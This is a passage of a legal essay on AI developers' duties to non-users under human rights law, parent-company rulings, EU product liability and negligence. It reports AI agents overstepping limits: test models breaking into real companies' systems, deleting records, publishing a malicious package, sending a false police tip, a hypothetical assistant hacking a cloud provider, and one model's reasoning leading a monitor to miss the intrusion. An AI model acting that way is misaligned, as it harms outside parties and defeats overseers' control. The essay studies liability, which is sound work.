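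Adams's death is harder to classify. If ChatGPT's replies strengthened her son's belief that she was trying to kill him, OpenAI contributed to the harm and should help put it right as far as possible. If the replies made no difference, OpenAI was at most linked to the harm through its relationship with him. Even that is uncertain, because the Principles define business relationships as those with partners, organisations in the supply chain and other "entities", and an individual user is not clearly any of these.

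### Wood's case for leverage

Stepan Wood, a Canadian law professor, thought that Ruggie had thrown out too much. Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, agrees that power alone is not a source of responsibility. Otherwise a prosperous Canadian company with no connection to Cambodia would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could. But he argues that a company should use its leverage, even over harm to which it contributed nothing, when four conditions hold:

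1. The company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the perpetrator, or the interest under threat is closely related to its activities or products.
2. It can make an appreciable contribution to improving matters, alone or with others.
3. It can do so at an acceptable cost to itself.
4. The threat to someone's human rights is substantial.

Wood starts from a stranger's duty to rescue, as in the example of the canal. Because this duty falls on anyone who happens to be there, he thinks it reasonable to limit it to emergencies and to help that places little burden on the rescuer. He expects a company with a prior connection to the situation to act in less urgent cases and to accept a somewhat greater burden. The strength of the responsibility varies with all four conditions. The company is responsible for making a reasonable effort, not for guaranteeing a result.

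Several of his examples resemble the position of AI developers. If children sniff a company's glue to get high, or police use its products to commit abuses, he thinks the maker has a stronger responsibility to act than a company that makes no such products. By contrast, he would not require a Norwegian oil company in Nigeria to protest a court's sentence of death by stoning in a part of the country where the company does no business, if it has no other tie to the case.

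Wood also claims that the Guiding Principles accept a modest version of his view, since they expect companies to act on some harms "even if they have not contributed to those impacts". If the company did nothing to bring the harm about, he reasons, its responsibility must come from its ability to influence those who did. This seems wrong, because a company with no leverage would then have no responsibility, yet the Principles tell such a company to look for ways to gain leverage and, if it cannot, to consider ending the relationship. The company's link to the harm creates the responsibility, and its leverage affects what it should do.

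Wood's own theory is fairly similar to Ruggie's. He concludes that the extent of a company's responsibility depends mostly on its connections. His main disagreement with Ruggie is about which connections count. He would include political and social ties as well as commercial ones, and links that run through several suppliers. He also thinks companies can have a responsibility to do good as well as to avoid or reduce harm.

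Wood's argument is stronger on rescue. The passer-by at the canal has a duty because he is able to help, even though "can implies ought" is a fair objection to making rich companies responsible for everything. Ruggie himself later accepted that natural disasters and public health emergencies may give anyone able to help a compelling reason to do so for a time.

Wood's reply about manipulation is weaker. He says that a company's responsibility never excuses a government from its own, which is true, but Ruggie was worried about incentives. A government that can count on chatbot companies to notice dangerous users has less reason to pay for crisis services, even if its own responsibility is unchanged.

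Under Wood's conditions, OpenAI probably had some responsibility to protect Adams. It had no relationship with her, but it made the product that was reinforcing her son's delusion, her life was at stake, and changing the chatbot's answers might have helped. The cost condition is a problem, though, because it counts only the cost to the company. Having people read users' conversations and report alarming ones to the police might cost OpenAI little money but considerably reduce the privacy of millions of users who posed no danger. The Guiding Principles handle this better, at least when a company is considering ending a relationship, because under them it should assess whether doing so would harm other people's rights. Wood's theory needs a similar condition to determine how far a developer should go to protect non-users from its customers.

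### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

Private law offers more direct evidence for premise 2, because courts have considered when one company's power over another creates duties to outsiders. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a company based in Britain, alleging that a copper mine run by its Zambian subsidiary had polluted the water they depended on. The UK Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in England. It held that owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to control, supervise or advise it, but does not by itself create a duty of care to the people the subsidiary harms. The duty depends on how far the parent used that opportunity. A parent might also owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries and then failed to do so.

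Two Nigerian communities made a similar claim over oil spills in *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021). The Supreme Court again let the case go ahead, but warned against treating control as a test in itself. A parent may have full legal control over a subsidiary but leave its management to others, or it may run one part of the subsidiary's business without controlling the rest. Whether the parent owes a duty depends on how far it took over or shared the management of the activity that caused the harm. Both judgments decided only whether the claims could go to trial, not whether the parent was liable.

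These rulings partly support premise 2. Vedanta and Shell are not states, and the people who sued them had no contract with them. But the duty arises from power that a company has used, whereas Pettit thinks that merely holding unchecked power over someone wrongs them. The law on parent companies also demands less than Wood does, who thinks that unused leverage can be a reason to act.

A parent can reduce its risk by staying out of its subsidiary's affairs, a drawback that resembles the families' objection about troop numbers in *Al-Skeini*. Similarly, a developer that monitored how deployers used its model might owe more to non-users than one that released the model and then ignored it. The rule about public claims removes part of this incentive to stay uninvolved, because a developer that advertises its safety checks could not easily abandon them.

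The most far-reaching example so far concerns the Fundão dam in south-east Brazil, which held waste from an iron ore mine. It collapsed on 5 November 2015, killing 19 people and polluting hundreds of kilometres of river. Samarco owned and operated the mine. The mining groups BHP and Vale each owned half of Samarco, BHP through a chain of subsidiaries, according to Serle Court's *Município de Mariana v BHP [2025] EWHC 3001 (TCC)*. More than 620,000 people, businesses, municipalities and other bodies sued BHP in England.

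On 14 November 2025 Mrs Justice O'Farrell found BHP liable. Both sides had agreed that Brazilian law applied (Linklaters, *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*), so the judgment does not show how English law would treat the same facts. Brazilian environmental law makes anyone directly or indirectly responsible for a polluting activity strictly liable for the damage. The judge found that BHP and Vale were Samarco's "directing mind". According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, she found that BHP took part "at every level", from strategy to detailed operational matters, and had assumed responsibility for assessing and controlling risk.

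Strict liability alone would not show that BHP had failed in a duty, but the judge also held that BHP's control of Samarco and its management of the dam created a duty to act to remedy the dam's defects, as Linklaters notes. She rejected a separate claim that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. The judgment was at first instance, and lawyers expected an appeal.

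The duty to repair the dam is about as close as private law comes to a control-based duty. BHP had a duty to protect the people living below the dam because it had power over the dam, even though it did not govern them. The Inter-American Court used similar reasoning when it based a state's jurisdiction on control over the source of cross-border pollution. Power can therefore create duties even when its holder is not a state, at least when the holder runs the dangerous activity itself. Such a duty is much narrower than a state's. BHP had to make the dam safe, but nobody suggested that it had to protect the people downstream from burglary or provide them with schools.

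## What AI developers control

An AI developer controls its model much as BHP controlled the Fundão dam, but more companies and people can influence a model before it harms a stranger. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened, lists eight kinds of company or person who can shape what an agent does, from the model developer to the end user. The ninth entry covers third parties whom the agent affects, and describes their control as limited to challenging a decision or seeking a remedy afterwards. Non-users therefore control almost nothing, but this does not show that developers control what happens to them, since someone else on the list may have that control, or nobody may.

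### From training to updates

A developer has almost sole control over a model's training. It chooses the data, the behaviour to reward and the tests the model must pass, and these choices affect how much risk the model poses. When Anthropic simulated the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time, although Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour in the real world. If the improvement is real, it makes everyone with a computer somewhat safer without giving Anthropic power over any one of them.

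Testing can affect particular people because a model under test may reach real systems if something goes wrong. Cases A and B arose from Anthropic's testing or internal use. The developer may share control at this stage with whoever builds or runs the test. Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises in case A, and Anthropic has said either company could have reduced the risk by reviewing the logs more thoroughly.

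Developers alone normally decide whether to release a model. This decision may change the risk to non-users more than any other, but it is also the least specific to particular people, because nobody knows at that point which non-users the model will affect.

After release, the developer sets the terms of access, including who may use the model, for what purposes and with which safeguards. The deployer decides what data the agent can read, change or delete, and whether a person must approve its actions. The user sets the task. A hotel chain knows that its booking agent will deal with guests and suppliers, while the developer may know only that a hotel chain has an account. The IMDA paper describes a general pattern in which the parties closest to the eventual use know most about the risks but can do least about the model's underlying behaviour.

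Monitoring can bring a particular non-user to the developer's attention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 the company disrupted attempts to use Claude for scams, surveillance and cyberattacks, among other things, and passed information to the authorities where appropriate. An employee who reads the log of a scam in progress may see the intended victim's name, and the developer can then act to help that particular person.

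Developers can use this power only if they notice when it is needed. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring may not work well for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Anthropic's experience partly supports him. It found that its new live monitors reliably block the behaviour seen in case A. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

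A developer that runs the model can also stop it. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, the day its review first found signs of internet access. It could have halted them at any time, but the incidents dated back months, and each run had involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Deployers and users can usually stop their own agents too, and may notice a problem sooner.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, show why a developer's knowledge matters. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four groups against five AI companies, alleges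 instead that OpenAI discovered the incident only days later. On the first account, OpenAI let identifiable agents keep running when it could have stopped them, while on the second it had the same power but did not know there was any reason to use it.

A developer that learns of a failure can retrain or withdraw the model or add a filter, which reduces the risk to other non-users but comes too late for those the model has already harmed. Deployers share this control if they can choose which version to run.

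The developer also keeps the logs, which gives it power over particular people after the harm. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and whether they found out depended largely on Anthropic, which by then knew who they were. The Philadelphia police similarly depended on the developer, since they could not tell from the tip that a machine had written it. A developer's power over a non-user is easiest to identify at this stage, even though that power does not include control over the harm itself.

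### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Much of this control exists only if the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A developer can cut off a hosted customer, as IMDA notes, but cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

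Developers control training and testing in much the same way whether they host a model or release it for download. After release, the developer of a downloadable model has a licence instead of enforceable terms of access, and it may be unable to find people who ignore the licence. It cannot see what the copies do or stop an agent that runs on one. It can publish a safer version, but people may keep the old one or train the safeguards out of the new one. The release decision therefore matters far more than it does for a hosted model, because it is the developer's last chance to control the risk.

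The control principle could encourage developers to give up control. In *Loizidou*, the duty followed from the fact of control, so a state that withdrew its troops would also lose the duty. If developers' duties worked the same way, a company could shed most of them by publishing its model's weights, even though non-users might then be in more danger. The rule on parent companies creates a similar incentive to stay uninvolved.

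It is best to judge the developer by the control it had when it decided to release the model. An engineer who opens a dam's gates is responsible for releasing the water even though he cannot get it back. This standard supports a duty to take care over the release, but not a continuing duty to monitor or stop the copies, because the developer has no means of doing so.

A developer that hosts its model may still not see clearly how it is being used. In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains a widely used Python library rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent wrote and published an article attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, according to the volunteer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog). Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, expects the evidence in such a case to include records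 of the agent switching between models. A developer whose model did part of the work might have seen only a few harmless requests.

On Pettit's account of domination, the wrong is the ability to interfere with someone with impunity, and an operator whom nobody can identify has that impunity. Developers of hosted models can often remove it by using account records to identify the operator, but developers of downloadable weights usually cannot.

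### "Manufacturer's control" in European law

European legislators have had to decide how long a software maker remains in control of its product. Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's new law on defective products, replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, which covers AI systems. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

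Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product into circulation. That defence suits products such as kettles, which manufacturers do not alter after sale. The new directive adds the concept of the "manufacturer's control", which continues while the manufacturer can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through a third party. The concept also covers changes and added components that others supply with the manufacturer's authorisation or consent.

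If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, a court can assess the product's safety as of the time that control ended and can consider any ability the product has to keep learning. The manufacturer also cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software within its control, including a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, but a company that leaves a product unsafe by not issuing them may have to pay for the harm.

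A hosted model is clearly within its developer's control for as long as the developer runs it. Downloadable weights are harder to classify. Their developer can publish a new version, which on a literal reading is an ability to supply updates. But according to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer should not be liable for the lack of an update that the owner failed to install. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for that product.

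Any individual who suffers a covered kind of damage can claim, including a bystander who never bought or used the product. The range of damage covered is narrower, and includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If the three cases had happened in Europe under the new rules, the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted could not have claimed, because it is not an individual. Copying people's data does not destroy it, and the Philadelphia police reported no loss. Only Adams's death would clearly have qualified, although her family would still have had to prove that ChatGPT was defective and caused it.

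The directive gives some support to the idea that control over a product should carry responsibility towards strangers. But control determines how long the manufacturer is responsible for the product's condition, and the injured person's claim comes from the injury. That person does not have to be in the manufacturer's power, so the directive's idea of control is much closer to the Inter-American Court's control over the source of harm than to a jailer's control over a prisoner.

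### The tests applied to the three cases

The control tests apply to states, so using them on companies is an analogy. Using them this way means assuming that premise 2 is true in order to test premise 3.

| Test | Case A: intrusions | Case B: false tip | Case C: Suzanne Adams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over an area | No. The models got into computer systems, not places where people live | No. Anthropic held no territory | No. OpenAI held no territory |
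| Control over a person | No. Anthropic neither detained nor targeted anybody | No. The police were free to ignore the tip | No. Her son killed her, and he was not acting for OpenAI |
| Control over interests (General Comment 36) | Arguably, for people whose data the models copied or deleted, if the harm was foreseeable | Doubtful. The spam filter decided whether the tip reached detectives | Probably not. OpenAI could change what her son read but could not decide whether she lived |
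| Control over the source of harm (OC-23/17) | Yes, if the harm was significant. Anthropic could stop the tests, and did | Probably not. Anthropic controlled the model, but the harm was hardly significant | Partly. OpenAI controlled ChatGPT, but the causal link is in dispute |
| Attribution | Yes, though Irregular contributed | Yes. Anthropic ran the model for its own purposes | Yes for the chatbot's replies, no for the killing |

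The attribution row is easier to fill in for a developer than for a state. The European Court had to establish that the separatists in eastern Ukraine depended completely on Russia, because they could have acted for themselves. A model has no legal existence apart from the people and companies that run it, so in cases A and B its acts could be attributed only to the developer or to another company that took part.

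Case A comes closest to satisfying the area test. An intruder with full access to a server can read, change or delete what is there and lock out its owners, much as an occupying army controls a town. The European Court has also accepted that control over territory can be brief. But the area test exists because people living under an occupier need somebody to secure their rights, and a server has no inhabitants. The intruder controls some of the owners' interests, which the wider test covers.

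Even under that test, case A is weaker than the dam example. The engineers know about the village before they open the gates, whereas Anthropic did not know that its test machines were connected to the internet. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute is closer to the dam example because the institute deliberately turned on internet access. This was its normal practice in such tests at the time, although Anthropic reports that the practice has since stopped. But because the institute chose to turn on access, it had the clearest control over the danger, rather than the developer.

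In cases A and B, Anthropic trained the models, gave them their tasks and ran them. It was developer, deployer and user at once, so these cases show a developer's control at its greatest. The IMDA group considered a more typical arrangement, a hypothetical in which Alice uses a personal assistant that one company built on another company's model. She tells it to sign her up for a class at midnight and to ask before it does anything drastic. When the assistant cannot open the document that holds her details, it hacks into the cloud provider that stores the document and exposes other people's files. According to its reasoning, it would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

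The model developer in this story could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably. The company that built the assistant could have required approval for risky actions, and Alice could have stayed awake. The group thought the break-in might still have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In that case, the developer would have had some control over how likely such a break-in was, but hardly any over whether it happened to this cloud provider on this night.

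Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on the kind of power premise 1 requires. If premise 1 requires physical control over a person or territory, developers do not have it in any of the three cases. If control over the source of harm is enough, a developer that runs its own agents has it, and one that hosts a model for others has a share of it.

### The developer picks no victim

Critics can object that a developer has no power over people it has never identified. Anthropic did not choose any of the organisations in case A. Mythos 5 did not target the security vendor, but it published a malicious package that the vendor's scanner installed automatically during the hour or so it was online. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company.

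This objection defeats any argument from *Carter*, where the killers' targeting of Litvinenko was part of what gave them control over him. It is much weaker against arguments based on control over the source of harm. A factory owner whose smoke drifts over a village has not singled out any villager but can still shut the factory. Duties not to cause harm are normally owed to anyone who could be harmed.

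The same problem arose in the IMDA group over proximity, the closeness between the parties that negligence law often requires. According to the paper, a duty to everyone an agent might affect could amount to a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that actors with more control over where, when and how an agent operates are closer to its potential victims and should have had them in mind. This is a good argument against the company that deploys an agent, because that company chooses where and when it operates, but a weaker one against a developer that supplies only the model.

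Opus 4.7 is a harder case, because it recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. If a soldier had done this, his government could hardly deny having picked a victim. With software, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about trades made by two computer programs at about 250 times the market rate, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. A dissenting judge would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought of the result. Under the majority's approach, nobody at Anthropic chose the company. But *Quoine* concerned programs that follow fixed rules. As the IMDA paper points out, extending it to AI agents could let companies that control them avoid liability whenever the agents do something unexpected.

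### The agent acts unpredictably

It also seems odd to say that a developer controls something it cannot predict. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how an agent's autonomy can shield everyone involved. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, so neither appears to have intended or foreseen the harm. The paper proposes examining the system's observable features, such as its goals and safety design, and tracing them back to the people who chose them.

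A developer may know what kind of harm an agent could do without being able to predict its particular actions. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its owner might never have foreseen theft, but could have foreseen that the agent might lose people money, which is generally all the law requires. In case A, Anthropic had instructed its models to break into computers, and that was the harm they did. The IMDA group accepted, however, that general-purpose agents may one day cause kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

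Behaviour that a developer did not foresee can also be regular. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict what Mythos 5 would do, but the model did it in most runs once the company built a suitable test. When Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model carried out the attack much less often. Behaviour that a developer can measure and alter is to some extent within its control. But Anthropic admits that building tests that reliably predict behaviour after release is an unsolved problem.

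People choose how much freedom an AI agent has, for example by giving it a web browser or not limiting its spending. California has adopted a version of this reasoning. According to Yao, its law AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim merely by saying that the system acted autonomously.

Desai and Riedl (2026) think that fears of unpredictable agents are exaggerated. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out that agents usually deal with outside services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain requests, and that training to follow human values limits them further. This argument is persuasive for tasks like booking flights or ordering groceries. But these limits did not stop the models in case A, which got in through weak passwords and exposed pages, or the model in case B, which used an ordinary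 public form. The argument does show that the owners of outside systems share control over the outcome. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package, and the police site's spam filter stopped the tip. However, a stranger's success in limiting the damage is no reason to hold the developer less responsible for creating the danger.

An AI agent's unpredictability weakens the claim that its developer has power over a particular person. Until somebody notices what the agent is doing, the developer can make harm to that person more or less likely but cannot decide whether it happens.

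### The user directs it

In most commercial use, the developer does not give the instructions. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper by the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of agent autonomy, with responsibility shifting from users to developers as autonomy increases. It takes the idea from British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The principle is sensible, but an agent's autonomy can change within a single task. Alice was in control when she gave the instruction, but not by the time of the break-in.

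Yao deals with this by classifying each harmful step separately and treating control as one factor beside authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the task. A court would use the agent's logs to answer four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
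4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

If a user sets a lawful goal and the agent chooses a harmful way to reach it, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to them. Responsibility then tends to fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom. If the agent abandons the goal altogether, he compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a substantial departure from the job, which frees the employer from liability. He would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The frolic comparison doesn't explain why liability should pass to the developer, because a human employee on a frolic remains liable. Yao relies on product liability for that step, which holds developers responsible because they made the product.

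In case B, the false tip was a bad means to an assigned end, not a frolic, because filling in a form was one way of performing a task on a web page. The fault lay in letting the model send something to outsiders without confirmation. In case A, too, Anthropic found that the models never pursued any goal other than the exercises it had set, although in some cases they tried to stop. Control, authorisation and foreseeability therefore all point to the developer, and there was hardly any deviation to weigh against them.

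Yao's framework is much less helpful in case C. His four examples include an agent that promised a sponsorship its user could not afford and a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, but none involves a user who attacks somebody else. Soelberg decided what to discuss with ChatGPT and decided to kill his mother. OpenAI authorised neither the belief nor the killing. It had power over Adams only through its leverage over her son, so Ruggie's objection applies, and any duty to her would have to rest mainly on what the chatbot's replies contributed.

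A developer that knew of a particular threat would have a stronger connection to the victims. In September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who were present at a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company knew from the chief suspect's ChatGPT messages that he was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). If they are right, OpenAI, much like the passer-by at the canal, could easily have helped people in danger. It still did not have the kind of control over them that a jailer has over a prisoner.

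## Negligence law and people outside the contract

Drivers owe care to pedestrians they have never met. The duty exists because careless driving could injure pedestrians, not because drivers have them in their power. If AI developers owe non-users care for the same reason, the control principle may add nothing, and premise 4 fails. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) take roughly this position in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already requires developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to "everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities", even if it has no contract with them.

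### The neighbour principle

In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer who made something carelessly was usually liable only to whoever had bought it from him. The best-known case to reject that rule began in August 1928, when May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. A friend had paid, so Donoghue had no contract with the café owner or the manufacturer. She said that a decomposed snail had come out of the opaque bottle and that she had fallen ill. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the manufacturer had owed her a duty of care if her account was true. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether there had been a snail in the bottle.

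Lord Atkin, one of the majority, held that everyone must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeably injuring their neighbours. He defined neighbours as people "so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind. New York's highest court had reached a similar result in 1916, in a case about a car with a defective wheel. In 1969 California's Supreme Court extended product liability to bystanders, in a case where part of a car fell off and the car hit another one. It thought bystanders deserved more protection than buyers because buyers can inspect what they buy.

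Someone who sues for negligence today has to establish four things:

1. Duty: the defendant had to take care towards people in the claimant's position. Judges usually decide this, and if the answer is no, the claim fails without a trial.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
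4. Harm: the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Two years before the incidents in case A came to light, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. Anthropic could likewise foresee that a model trying to break into computers might reach a real one if somebody left an internet connection open, so it very probably owed a duty of care to the owners of systems on the internet.

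To contest breach, Anthropic could point out that developers normally run such tests without the usual safeguards, but that would not settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, cites a 1932 American ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet also takes very little effort. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards can also serve as legal evidence of what reasonable care involves.

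Causation is harder to prove for people who do not know what happened to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a victim who never learns that the criminal who stole their bank login used an AI system. Similarly, the organisations in case A that had not noticed the intrusions could make little use of their right to sue until Anthropic told them.

Negligence also has no equivalent of the jurisdiction test in the European Convention. A court may apply foreign law or send a case elsewhere, but a careless company cannot defend itself against an injured foreigner's claim by arguing that it never controlled her. The rival view is therefore right about bodily injury and property damage. A developer whose own model does the damage owes a duty of care to strangers, and that duty does not depend on a control principle. The developer's control matters to breach, because it determines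 what precautions the company could have taken.

### Duties to control other people

Judges treat a defendant who hurts someone differently from one who fails to stop somebody else from doing it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American case law that many courts follow, starts in section 315 from the rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct to protect a third. It makes exceptions for special relationships, either with the potential victim or with the person who may do the harm. Sections 316 to 319 deal with the person who may do the harm:

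- Parents must take reasonable care to control their young children.
- Employers must do the same with employees who are on their premises or using their equipment, even outside working hours.
- Someone who lets another person use his land or belongings must control that person if he is present, is able to, and has reason to know that he should.
- Anyone who takes charge of a person he knows to be dangerous must take reasonable care to restrain him.

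Custody is one of the special relationships with a victim. Under section 314A, someone who takes another person into custody, and so deprives him of his normal means of protecting himself, must protect him from unreasonable risks. This rule is the narrowest form of premise 1. It also supports premise 2, because it applies to private custodians as well as governments.

The duties in sections 316 to 319 differ because they rest on the defendant's ability to control another person. In 1962, seven boys from a borstal, a British institution for young offenders, were on an island in Poole Harbour with three officers. The officers went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the government could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care. The officers had custody of the boys, and the boats moored nearby were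 an obvious means of escape. Lord Diplock would have limited the duty to people with property close enough for escaping prisoners to steal or damage.

Nobody suggested that the officers in *Dorset Yacht* had any power over the yacht's owner. Their duty to the owner came from their power over someone else, whereas in premise 1 power over a person creates duties to that same person. This is the closest that negligence law comes to the duty that non-users like Suzanne Adams need. It requires OpenAI to have had something like an officer's control over her son, but not over Adams herself.

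American courts have sometimes imposed a duty on defendants who had less control. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he meant to kill a young woman, whom he did not name but who was easy to identify. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Poddar was an outpatient, so the psychologist could not control where he went. The duty rested more on the therapist's relationship with the patient and professional ability to recognise danger than on control.

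The same court soon set a limit in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened any identifiable child. California later passed a statute that confines therapists' duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

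The power to intervene does not by itself create a duty to protect. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), young athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's national body and the US Olympic Committee. The committee could regulate the national body, but an appeal court rejected the claim against the committee because it had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. The California Supreme Court agreed that judges cannot create a duty to protect from policy considerations alone. This is close to Ruggie's objection that "can" does not imply "ought", and it is the law in the state where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

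An AI company arguably resembles the owner in section 318, who lets someone use his property while he is present, more than it resembles a parent, employer or jailer. A car owner sitting beside a reckless driver must tell him to slow down. The developer of a hosted model is in a similar position, since it can see the conversation and end it. But ending it only takes away the tool. If OpenAI had closed Soelberg's account, he would still have been living with his mother.

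### A speed filter and a radio contest

A non-user can avoid the special-relationship problem if the company's own conduct made the third person dangerous. *Maynard v. Snap* (2022) concerned a feature of the messaging app Snapchat that let users display their speed on a photo or video. In 2015 a driver in Georgia allegedly accelerated to more than 100 miles an hour while using the feature and hit the car of Wentworth Maynard, who was not using Snapchat and was severely injured. A lower court had held that Snap owed Maynard no duty to prevent other people from misusing its product.

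Georgia's Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to reduce the foreseeable risks of its designs, including risks from users who misuse the product on purpose. The court did not decide whether Snap had been careless or had caused the crash. It also did not need to find that Snap had any power over the driver, because the complaint was about Snap's own design choice.

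California had a similar precedent in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced to get there, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The station argued that it had no special relationship with the teenagers, but the court held that its duty did not require one because the contest itself had created the risk.

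Adams's case differs in that the station wanted its listeners to hurry, whereas OpenAI had no interest in anyone attacking his mother. But the legal question is whether the risk was foreseeable, not what the company wanted. If ChatGPT's design made it likely to endorse paranoid beliefs about real people, the estate can argue that OpenAI contributed to the danger, without having to show that the company should have policed its users.

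Not every court would follow Georgia. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who point this out, expect states to differ about AI in the same way.

### What negligence leaves out

The general duty protects people much better against physical injury and property damage than against financial loss, emotional harm or damage to their reputations. In 2015 and 2016, gas leaked for months from a storage field near Los Angeles. Thousands of households moved out, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that the gas company owed those businesses no duty in negligence to prevent purely economic losses. The judges could not find a clear limit to such liability, much as the European Court could not find one for jurisdiction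 over climate victims.

Personal data also fits negligence law badly. A Georgia state employee accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the details of more than 4,700 benefit claimants to about a thousand people. Three years before *Maynard*, the same court found that the state had owed the claimants no duty to protect the information. In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court had found that an employer did owe such a duty to employees whose data hackers stole. In case A, the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted could argue that the records were its property. The people whose data the model copied would have a much weaker claim, at least until somebody misused the data.

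In case B, nobody had a claim, because carelessness without harm is not a civil wrong. The delay in telling the police falls outside negligence for the same reason.

Other torts cover these losses when a human causes them deliberately. A hacker who copied the same files could face prosecution and civil claims that don't require physical injury. Most of these rules depend on the wrongdoer's intent. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and Stanciuc reports that lawyers find it hard to attribute that intent to an AI agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil warns that, because of this gap, nobody might be liable for what an agent does.

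Taken literally, the warning is too broad. If an agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the family can sue the developer for negligence without proving intent. The gap arises when negligence does not cover the kind of loss suffered and the only actor with anything like an intention is a machine. A claimant in case A could argue that Anthropic did order a break-in and merely hit the wrong network, just as someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake is still liable for it. But that person means to take that particular umbrella, while nobody at Anthropic meant to touch any real company's system.

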